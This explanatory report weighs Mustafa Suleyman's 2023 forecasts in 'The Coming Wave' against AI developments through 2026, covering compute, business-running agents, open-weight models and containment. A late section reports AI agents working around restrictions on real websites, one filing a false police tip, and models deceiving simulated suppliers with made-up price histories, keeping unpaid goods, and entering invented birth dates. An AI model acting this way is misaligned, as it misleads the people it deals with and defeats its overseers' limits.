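# Mustafa Suleyman's September 2023 forecasts of "the coming wave" and how they have turned out

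## What Suleyman argued in September 2023, and where he said it

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. On September 5, 2023, while he was running another AI company, Inflection AI, Crown published his book *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. The title is his name for a group of new technologies that he expects to spread through society together. The main two are AI and synthetic biology, which involves designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones.

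In the book and the interviews around it, Suleyman made three forecasts about AI. First, AI systems would reach human-level performance on a very wide range of tasks within about three years. Second, powerful models would become cheap and easy to copy, giving small groups and even individuals abilities that only large organizations or states had held before. Third, states would struggle to contain the technology while it weakened them.

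By September 2023, Suleyman had spent thirteen years in the AI industry. Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, interviewed him that month and summarized his earlier life. Suleyman left Oxford without finishing his degree, helped to set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, and worked with London's mayor on human rights policy. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman ran its applied AI work until 2019, when he moved to a policy job at Google's parent company. He left in 2022 to start Inflection with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Inflection had about 40 staff, more than a billion dollars of investment and one product, a chatbot called Pi that offered conversation and emotional support. Pi did not write code, and other developers could not build on it.

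Some of his pessimism about controlling AI came from trying to do it inside Google. He told Wiblin that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale, and later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Google also set up an outside ethics council, with nine members by his count. It collapsed within a week, after protests over the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google's parent company then no longer wanted to make DeepMind a global interest company. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of outside oversight.

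### The interviews

The episode list of The New York Times' *The Ezra Klein Show* has no conversation with Suleyman from September 2023 up to April 12, 2024, although lists of his appearances that autumn sometimes include one. Klein announced a three-month book leave on July 25, 2023, and the September episodes were about climate, book bans, self-care and Donald Trump's indictments. Several later episodes were about AI, including one with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. An episode of July 11, 2023, on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, may be the source of the mix-up. A podcast directory can miss an episode, so the list does not prove that the two men never spoke, but no transcript of such a conversation has come to light.

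Four other interviews with Suleyman came out in those weeks. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris released the earliest, *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), on August 28; it ranges from DeepMind's game-playing programs to containment and open-source language models. *The Coming Wave* (Goldsmith and Suleyman, 2023) came out on the book's publication day on the podcast of Lawfare, a national security law site, and deals with what governments and firms can realistically do. Wiblin interviewed him for an hour the same week. In the last, the Center for Humane Technology's *Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* (2023), dated September 28, he talked about collectively saying no to some forms of progress.

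Most of his hosts were friendly. Jack Goldsmith, the Harvard law professor who conducted the Lawfare interview, and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, both supplied blurbs for the book's website, as did Hoffman, Suleyman's business partner. Wiblin liked the book too, but his transcript is the most useful of the four because he had collected questions from his listeners, and several of them were awkward.

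### The argument of the book

Suleyman starts from a historical pattern that he calls a "seemingly immutable law" in the book's opening pages, which appear in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024). Almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and eventually spreads widely. Competition drives the process, as inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and political leaders push ahead for their own reasons, without anyone directing the whole. According to Air University's *The Coming Wave*, a review by US Air Force captain Brad Worley, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones used across most of the economy, and treats the present wave as the 25th. His examples of failed resistance include the Ottoman Empire's attempt to hold back the printing press.

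The law is a little weaker than it sounds. People call a technology foundational partly because it spread, so a list of foundational technologies will leave out most of the inventions that societies dropped or restricted. History does support the narrower claim that a society which refuses a cheap and useful tool seldom keeps it out for long, and that is probably enough for Suleyman's purposes.

Suleyman also warns about loss of control. In *From the Page*, an excerpt his publisher posted after the paperback appeared, Suleyman (2025) gives examples of what he calls "revenge effects". Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers damaged the ozone layer without intending to. Suleyman argues that because inventors cannot foresee what millions of users will do, their initial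 good intentions do little to determine a technology's effects. He says society needs containment, which he defines as being able to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. Sometimes that includes preventing a technology from spreading at all.

This definition demands more than ordinary product regulation, which sets the terms for selling a product whose existence is taken for granted. Suleyman wants society to keep the power to shut a technology down. In the first chapter, which Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) offers as a sample of the German edition, he describes containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms working at every level.

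Why should this wave be harder to contain than the 24 before it? Suleyman names four features.

- **Asymmetry.** A small actor can do harm far out of proportion to its size. His most vivid case is a seminar shortly before the Covid pandemic, at which a professor pointed out that machines for printing DNA now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a workbench. One person, the professor said, probably already had the ability to kill a billion people. Suleyman does not name him, and he reports the remark without testing it.
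- **Hyper-evolution.** The technologies improve so fast that rules written for one version meet a different one.
- **Omni-use.** The same system serves a hospital and a fraudster, so a rule aimed at one use misses the others, and a ban on the system throws away the benefits along with the harms.
- **Autonomy.** The systems act with less and less human direction, which makes their behavior harder to predict.

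In a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) single out falling prices as a driver in Suleyman's thesis, because lower prices spur innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do and magnify each of the four features.

Suleyman also lists the incentives: rivalry between states, enormous financial rewards, and an open, decentralized research culture. No government wants to give up a strategic advantage while its rivals keep theirs, and no company wants to give up the market. He therefore thinks moratoriums are unlikely to happen at all.

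He argues that all of this weakens the nation-state, which he regards as the most important actor in containing technology, just when people need it most. In his view, the state depends on a bargain in which citizens let it monopolize force and expect order, public services, and protection from the side effects of new technology in return. The coming wave strains that bargain by simultaneously creating new means of violence, spreading false information on a large scale, eliminating jobs, and creating the risk of a catastrophic accident. It also concentrates some power in giant companies and authoritarian governments while shifting some to groups that can now live outside the usual structures of society.

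A government might respond by clamping down. To be sure that nobody is building a pathogen or a cyberweapon, it would have to watch nearly everybody nearly all the time, and Suleyman thinks a frightened public could come to accept this. The result would be a surveillance state with far better tools than any earlier one. He thinks giving up the technology would also be dangerous, because societies whose technology stagnates have tended to become unstable and collapse, and because the world needs new medicines and clean energy. Suleyman calls this the dilemma, because open access risks catastrophe, tight control risks dystopia, and going without has its own dangers. He sees a "narrow path" between them that shrinks as the technology gets cheaper and stronger.

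Suleyman's argument depends most on the claim that cheap access to AI could lead to catastrophe. If the most dangerous uses of AI still required rare skills, large laboratories or a lot of money, states could police a small number of places and leave everyone else alone, and the case for mass surveillance would be much weaker. Suleyman admits that the probability of any particular disaster may be low, but argues that the stakes are high enough for a low probability to matter. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much surveillance a small risk would justify.

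Suleyman expected resistance to all this, which he called "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from conclusions that seem too dark. A few years after founding DeepMind, he had shown a dozen or so leading technology founders and executives a slide from *The Simpsons* of townspeople marching with clubs and torches, and told them that the pitchforks were coming for people like them. They responded with blank looks and then a stream of objections. The habit is real, but it should be used with care as an argument, because people also reject gloomy forecasts when the forecasts are wrong, and the label fits both cases equally well.

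### His own stake in it

Suleyman calls himself biased in the first chapter on the question of whether AI matters, but his commercial interest was a more serious problem. His company, Inflection, kept its models private and competed with companies such as Meta, which released open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. Suleyman wanted limits on that practice for future generations of models, and such limits would have helped Inflection.

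When Wiblin raised open models, Suleyman himself brought up his conflict of interest. He said he could see why open-source developers were angry, and why his position looked like a successful man protecting his success. He insisted that he was sincere "even though it is a bit of a total conflict of interest", and hoped that other people would make the case too. Wiblin answered that he ran no AI company and thought Suleyman was right. The conflict is a reason to check how much of the forecast depends on Suleyman's word alone, though it is not evidence that the forecast was false.

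Wiblin asked whether Suleyman was speeding up the race he warned about, since he had written in favor of buying time and slowing down, and his company was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world. Suleyman said no. He argued that the main threat to the state comes from powerful abilities spreading to many hands, which training a large model does not by itself cause. He distinguished misuse, where people do harm with a model, from autonomy, where a model acts beyond human control, and put serious danger from autonomy about a decade away. He also argued that commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build the models whether or not he took part. Taking part had brought him to the White House that summer, when seven companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

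The point about the seat at the table has some merit. The point about incentives is weaker than he made it sound, since every other developer can say the same, and if they all do, nobody slows down. His book describes this as the containment problem, but here he used it as a reason to carry on. He did promise to eventually step back from models that improve themselves and models that set their own goals, but he left the timing to his own judgment.

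### What reviewers made of it

The trade press received *The Coming Wave* warmly, but specialists were more divided. Worley found it alarmist and thought it left too little room for the possibility that societies adapt gradually. A review on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years, found it surprisingly calm. That reviewer could only guess at what containment meant in practice, and noted that Suleyman gives a single sentence to avoiding self-improving and autonomous AI, about as much weight as he gives to keeping AI out of election campaigns. The complaint is fair, because Suleyman's definition of containment is clear enough but doesn't rank the dangers.

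The most thorough criticism came from Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) in *AI's Wave*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They credit Suleyman with treating AI as a technology that changes other technologies, as electricity did. But they say professional historians would find his wave metaphor simplistic, and they call many of his containment proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their example is his wish for an Apollo program on AI safety. Borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, they argue that the moon landing was daunting but had a clear endpoint, while an international safety program would have to work among people who disagree about the goal. They also doubt that European Union or United States leadership would be enough to establish global rules, or that any national or multilateral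 body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects. They ask whether Suleyman has fallen into pessimism aversion himself.

Khooshabeh and Underwood, an army scientist and a US Army colonel writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, agree with Suleyman about the containment problem but think he relies too heavily on the nation-state. They argue that no single state can expect to contain American or Chinese advances if almost anyone can eventually use them, and that the cooperation containment requires would mean giving up some sovereignty. This is a serious difficulty for the book, because Suleyman himself describes states as locked in competition. He calls for international treaties but doesn't explain why states that cannot risk slowing down alone would trust each other enough to slow down together.

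Suleyman does not seem to have answered these reviews in public. In September 2023 he had told Wiblin that he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist and was reporting what he saw. "If I'm wrong, rip it apart and let's debate it," he said.

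## Forecast one: how fast AI would become capable

Suleyman attached timeframes to three of the claims about AI capability he made to Wiblin. He said an AI could plausibly pass what he calls the Modern Turing Test within two years, by September 2025. He expected the largest models to be 1,000 times larger within three years, by September 2026, and Inflection's to be 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months, by March 2025. He thought AI that is dangerous in itself, because it acts or improves itself beyond human control, was about a decade away, around 2033.

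### The Modern Turing Test

A machine passes Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, if it can be mistaken for a human in conversation. Suleyman wanted to judge machines by what they can do. He proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million by running an online business for a few months. When Wiblin raised the two-year date, Suleyman pointed to what he called a "cheeky addition", the condition that the AI would have "minor human oversight". A person would register the company and manage the bank account. The AI would think up a product, arrange to have it manufactured, negotiate the price and find a supplier to ship it.

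Nobody seems to have run the test on exactly those terms, but Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs have let AI agents run several real and simulated businesses. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which the company described in June 2025, a version of its Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in the office lunchroom. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

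The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses mostly stopped, but AI was still nowhere near passing Suleyman's test in September 2025. Claudius had to ask a human before buying anything, and the agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to stock the shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The manager set a revenue target of only $15,000 for one quarter, while Suleyman's test calls for $900,000 in profit.

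Newer models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine, with suppliers who may try to cheat it and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finishing the year with $15,515 on average, 31 times its starting money. That beats Suleyman's tenfold return, but multiplying $500 is far easier than multiplying $100,000, and simulated customers are easier to win than real ones.

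Results with real customers have been mixed at best. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a good first two weeks for a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. Another agent, Luna, started with $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. According to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026), it used the money to lease a shop in San Francisco, haggle with suppliers and hire human staff. A week later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

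The closest thing to Suleyman's test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

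Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programs and energy-code reports for builders, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for human-run businesses. Neon lost $256 per business.

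Seventy-seven hours is a short time to judge a business, and many good ones lose money in their first week. Still, the agents started with bank accounts and payment processing, which Suleyman's condition allowed. They failed at the parts he expected the AI to handle, such as choosing a product that people want and finding buyers at a reasonable cost. By Faisal's account, Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Even a modest profit would fall far short of a tenfold return.

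Suleyman had only called a pass plausible, so the result doesn't strictly refute him. He has since moved the date. In December 2025 he told the podcast Moonshots (2025) that agents "don't really work yet" but would become very good "in the next couple of years". One of the hosts took this to mean that an AI would pass the Modern Turing Test by 2027, and Suleyman didn't correct him. That again put the test about two years away, as his 2023 forecast had.

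### A thousand times the compute

By "larger" Suleyman seems to have meant training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, since he went on to compare models in those terms. A common rule of thumb estimates it as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning,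 a later stage in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the leading model in September 2023, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Using that estimate, Suleyman's forecast works out as follows.

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
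| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | under 5 |
| Suleyman's forecast for Inflection, March 2025 | 2 × 10^27 | 100 |
| Suleyman's forecast for the frontier, September 2026 | 2 × 10^28 | 1,000 |

The Claude figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who says it covers some models that advanced the frontier. Those models used less than a two-hundredth of the compute that Suleyman forecast. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more, and other companies may have trained larger ones too.

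Even so, a thousandfold increase looks out of reach. It would have required compute to grow tenfold every year, the rate Suleyman was still describing on Moonshots as the assumption behind his test. A commenter on the forum post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* estimates that the largest training systems have grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022, or about 42-fold over three years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so a run of similar length on the biggest systems of 2026 would use about 144 times as much compute, or 3 × 10^27 operations. Even this generous upper estimate is only a seventh of what Suleyman forecast.

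His forecast for Inflection was doubtful from the start. He told Wiblin that the company would have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by December 2023, and that people could work out from this what it could train. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format then common for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 22,000 chips perform about 7.6 × 10^23 operations a day and would need about nine months to reach ten times GPT-4's compute, and more than seven years to reach 100 times. Wiblin had described the plan as "10x or 100x", and only the lower figure was realistic with those chips.

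The thousandfold forecast also conflicts with Suleyman's view, in the same interview, that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away. He said each new generation of chips gives two to three times more computing per dollar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Even if two new generations of chips had arrived within three years and each had tripled the computing per dollar, a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's would have cost about 111 times as much, or more than $11 billion.

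#### How capability rose anyway

Models improved greatly without the thousandfold increase. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of each operation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar comment from a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who says much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

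Reinforcement learning probably explains a good part of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with the leading companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing fits Kaplan's account well, though it doesn't prove the cause.

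Suleyman had anticipated part of this. He told Wiblin that developers were matching GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with models of about 2 billion. But he expected the savings to come mainly in running models, and said the compute needed for training wouldn't fall much. He underestimated how much training methods would improve and overestimated how fast compute would grow, and the two errors partly canceled out.

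#### What became of Inflection

Inflection never trained the giant model. Suleyman left for Microsoft in March 2024, six months into his 18-month forecast, and most of the staff went with him. Inflection had just released Inflection-2.5, which the company said used about 40% as much training compute as GPT-4.

On Moonshots, Suleyman gave his own explanation of what had gone wrong. Inflection, with a team of about 25, had raised $1.5 billion, largely to build a huge cluster of chips. Then Meta released its Llama models openly, and newer companies could build products on models others had paid to train. Suleyman said he "just got it wrong" and hadn't expected the biggest companies to give away such expensive models, although other people had predicted it.

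### Misuse first, autonomy later

Wiblin's listeners had noticed an apparent contradiction. Suleyman thought an AI might run a very profitable business within two years, but also that nobody would need to slow AI development for another ten. A model that can plan, negotiate and spend money well enough to make a million dollars would seem to be dangerous already.

Suleyman answered that misuse by people was a danger for the next couple of years, and that autonomy would become a danger only later. He added that "ten years" was only a rough way of saying medium term, and that there was a "nontrivial percentage" chance of some kind of existential threat within that time. He named two capabilities that could bring the date forward. One was autonomy by design, where developers build a model to set its own goals, use any tools and make decisions without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement,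 where a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself.

This only partly resolves the contradiction. An AI can run a shop under supervision without threatening anyone, but the skills that make an agent good at business are much the same ones that would make an uncontrolled agent dangerous. Wiblin also pointed out that many people were already trying to build agents that need less and less oversight. Suleyman treats autonomy as a feature that a developer decides to add. If it comes with general competence, or if customers demand it, the two dangers could arrive much less than eight years apart.

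The decade isn't over, so the forecast could still hold. Early evidence suggests that the capabilities he wanted to track have arrived faster than he expected.

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase every year, the rate at which Suleyman had expected compute to grow. Longer horizons mean that people can leave agents working alone for much longer, but they don't make a model uncontrollable, and succeeding half the time isn't enough for most real jobs.

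The evidence on self-improvement is less clear. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

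Part of the explanation may be that he was using the term loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors. Such help can be real without changing the overall pace much. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work about 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. This is one person's estimate, but the reasoning is sound. Help of this kind falls well short of what Suleyman had in mind, a model that retrains itself without people.

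The leading labs are nevertheless planning for that possibility now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits on their models' strength and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Responding to the proposal, Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Suleyman had told Wiblin in 2023 that he saw no evidence that AI was on a course that would require slowing down for this reason, but three years later senior scientists at two of the leading companies were discussing how to do so.

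AI agents have also begun to misbehave in small ways. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

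Models behaved similarly in the business trials. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their simulated suppliers. Opus made up price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In the trial with real businesses, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one.

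These failures show that Suleyman's two categories are incomplete, though none is the catastrophe he placed a decade away. No bad actor directed the models, and none of them had escaped human control. They broke rules while pursuing ordinary goals that people had given them. This kind of failure has already appeared in models that don't set their own goals, and it will matter more as agents take on longer and more important work.

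### His forecasts since then

Suleyman has kept making short-range forecasts at Microsoft. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that by June he was saying AI would automate mundane tasks over that period but would not take over white-collar jobs. Both statements could be true, since a job is more than a set of tasks, but the second is much milder.

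On December 7, 2026, he gave a third version, saying that AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks" probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. In *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) called this "slightly roomier" than the February forecast. It is also later than his 2023 forecast of human-level performance on a very wide range of tasks within about three years, so by his own account the 2023 forecast has slipped by a year or two. That forecast came true earliest in software, where METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimization tasks.

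He also said in December 2026 that training runs with 1,000 times today's compute were already "baked into the system". Lichtenberg reports no date by which these runs would happen, so this forecast is hard to check, unlike the 2023 version.

Suleyman has been more careful about superintelligence. On Moonshots he defined it as an AI that performs all tasks better than all humans combined and can keep improving itself, and he declined to say when it would arrive. He argued that the date hardly matters, because people need to decide now whether to build something they can't prove they can align or contain.

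His own position has changed a great deal. In 2023 he told Wiblin that Inflection wasn't trying to build a superintelligence and wasn't working on autonomy or self-improvement. By December 2025 he was running a superintelligence team of a few hundred people at Microsoft and calling himself "also an accelerationist". He still wanted strict limits on what such systems could do, but his definition of the AI the team was trying to build now included the ability to keep improving itself, which he had once named as a reason for pause.

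## Forecast two: powerful models would become cheap and widely available

Suleyman's second forecast was that powerful models would become cheap and widely available. Open-weight models worried him most, because a company can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

### What he said about open models

The best-known open-weight model in September 2023 was Llama 2, which Meta had released that July. Suleyman told Wiblin that the release had not raised the risk of catastrophe "in a material way whatsoever" and that it was "actually good" to have such models available. He thought a release should be judged by how much new risk it added, since much of the dangerous knowledge people worried about was already on the web.

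He did object to what he called "naive open source", meaning the publication of every new generation of frontier models. His concern was with models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond those of 2023, or 100 to 10,000 times larger. He said social media had given ordinary people the reach of a newspaper without a newspaper's accountability. Future models would similarly expand what people could do, and might give an individual the power of an organization or even a state.

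Suleyman's timing was confusing. He described naive open source as a problem "in 20 years' time", or about 2043, but under his thousandfold forecast models would have reached the middle of his danger range by September 2026. Wiblin wanted restrictions to start right away, before publishing everything became an accepted habit, and Suleyman called that "totally correct".

Someone had told Suleyman that stopping the spread of models was like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "a very good rebuttal" and agreed that the task was "insanely hard", but said people still needed to have the conversation. This is a weak reply, because talking about the spread doesn't stop it. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the interview, when he said that nobody can eliminate the risk from bad actors and that the aim is to make things as hard for them as possible. By that standard,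 a limit that only delays the spread can still be worth having.

### Open releases since Llama 2

Meta led in open models at first, and matched GPT-4 about 16 months after its release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores slightly above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index.

Chinese companies then moved ahead. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. R1 drew a lot of attention, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, to be the first open models good enough for many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Both models date from the summer of 2026.

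Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the frontier. When it launched in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot released its weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*), the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models.

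American companies, by contrast, have mostly kept the weights of their best models private. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index, but kept that model's weights private. Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025, scored no better than DeepSeek-V3 had three months earlier. A year later Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Even Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, has kept some of its stronger versions private.

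China also leads in use. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

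Moonshot had a practical reason to give away such an expensive model. Within three days of unveiling K3, it ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so K3 can spread much further than Moonshot's own capacity would allow. In the United States, Nvidia releases open models partly to sell more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

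Releasing a model openly is a business decision that a company can reverse, as Meta did, though it had done more than anyone to make open models respectable. The supply of open models near the frontier now depends on a handful of Chinese companies continuing to see an advantage in releasing them.

### How far behind, and how cheap

Suleyman told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least the next five years, but the gap has shrunk to months.

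Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The Hugging Face survey gives two to five months.

These figures probably make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune their models for a public test, and its questions can leak into training data, so private tests are a better guide to how a model will handle new problems.

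The lag in hacking ability also seems longer than the general one. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models and found them four to seven months behind. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Even the longest of these estimates is less than half the minimum Suleyman expected.

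Prices have fallen quickly too. AISI compared costs for two pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so performance was equal. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The saving was much smaller in the other pair, where Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI used advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.

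The discount is also smaller for models close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, while GLM-5.2, an older and weaker model, costs less than a tenth as much as Claude Fable 5.

Running a model also costs money, even when its weights are free. At half a byte per parameter, which is about as compact as is practical, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would require 18 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes. Few individuals own such a machine, though anyone can rent time on one. People can run smaller models on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

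Suleyman was right that powerful models would become cheap and widely available, but it happened sooner than he predicted. If open models trail the leading models by only months, governments and companies have far less time to prepare for each new ability than he assumed.

### Why a size limit would have missed this

Suleyman described the models he feared by their size. A government that wanted to act on his warning might therefore have banned the publication of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Epoch AI's estimates for four models show how such a ban would have worked.

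| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |

If the limit had been 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 used, the law would have allowed the publication of Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the limit. It would also have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which used a third of the limit but scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B.

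Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, with likely ranges of 130 to 138 for DeepSeek-V3 and 126 to 134 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the two models may be equally capable. Even then, DeepSeek-V3 would have reached the same level with less than a tenth of the compute, partly because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A lower limit wouldn't have solved the problem. A limit of 3 × 10^24 operations would have covered DeepSeek-V3, but also Llama 3 70B, which scored only 123. The limit would also have had to keep falling. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used about 28% as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher.

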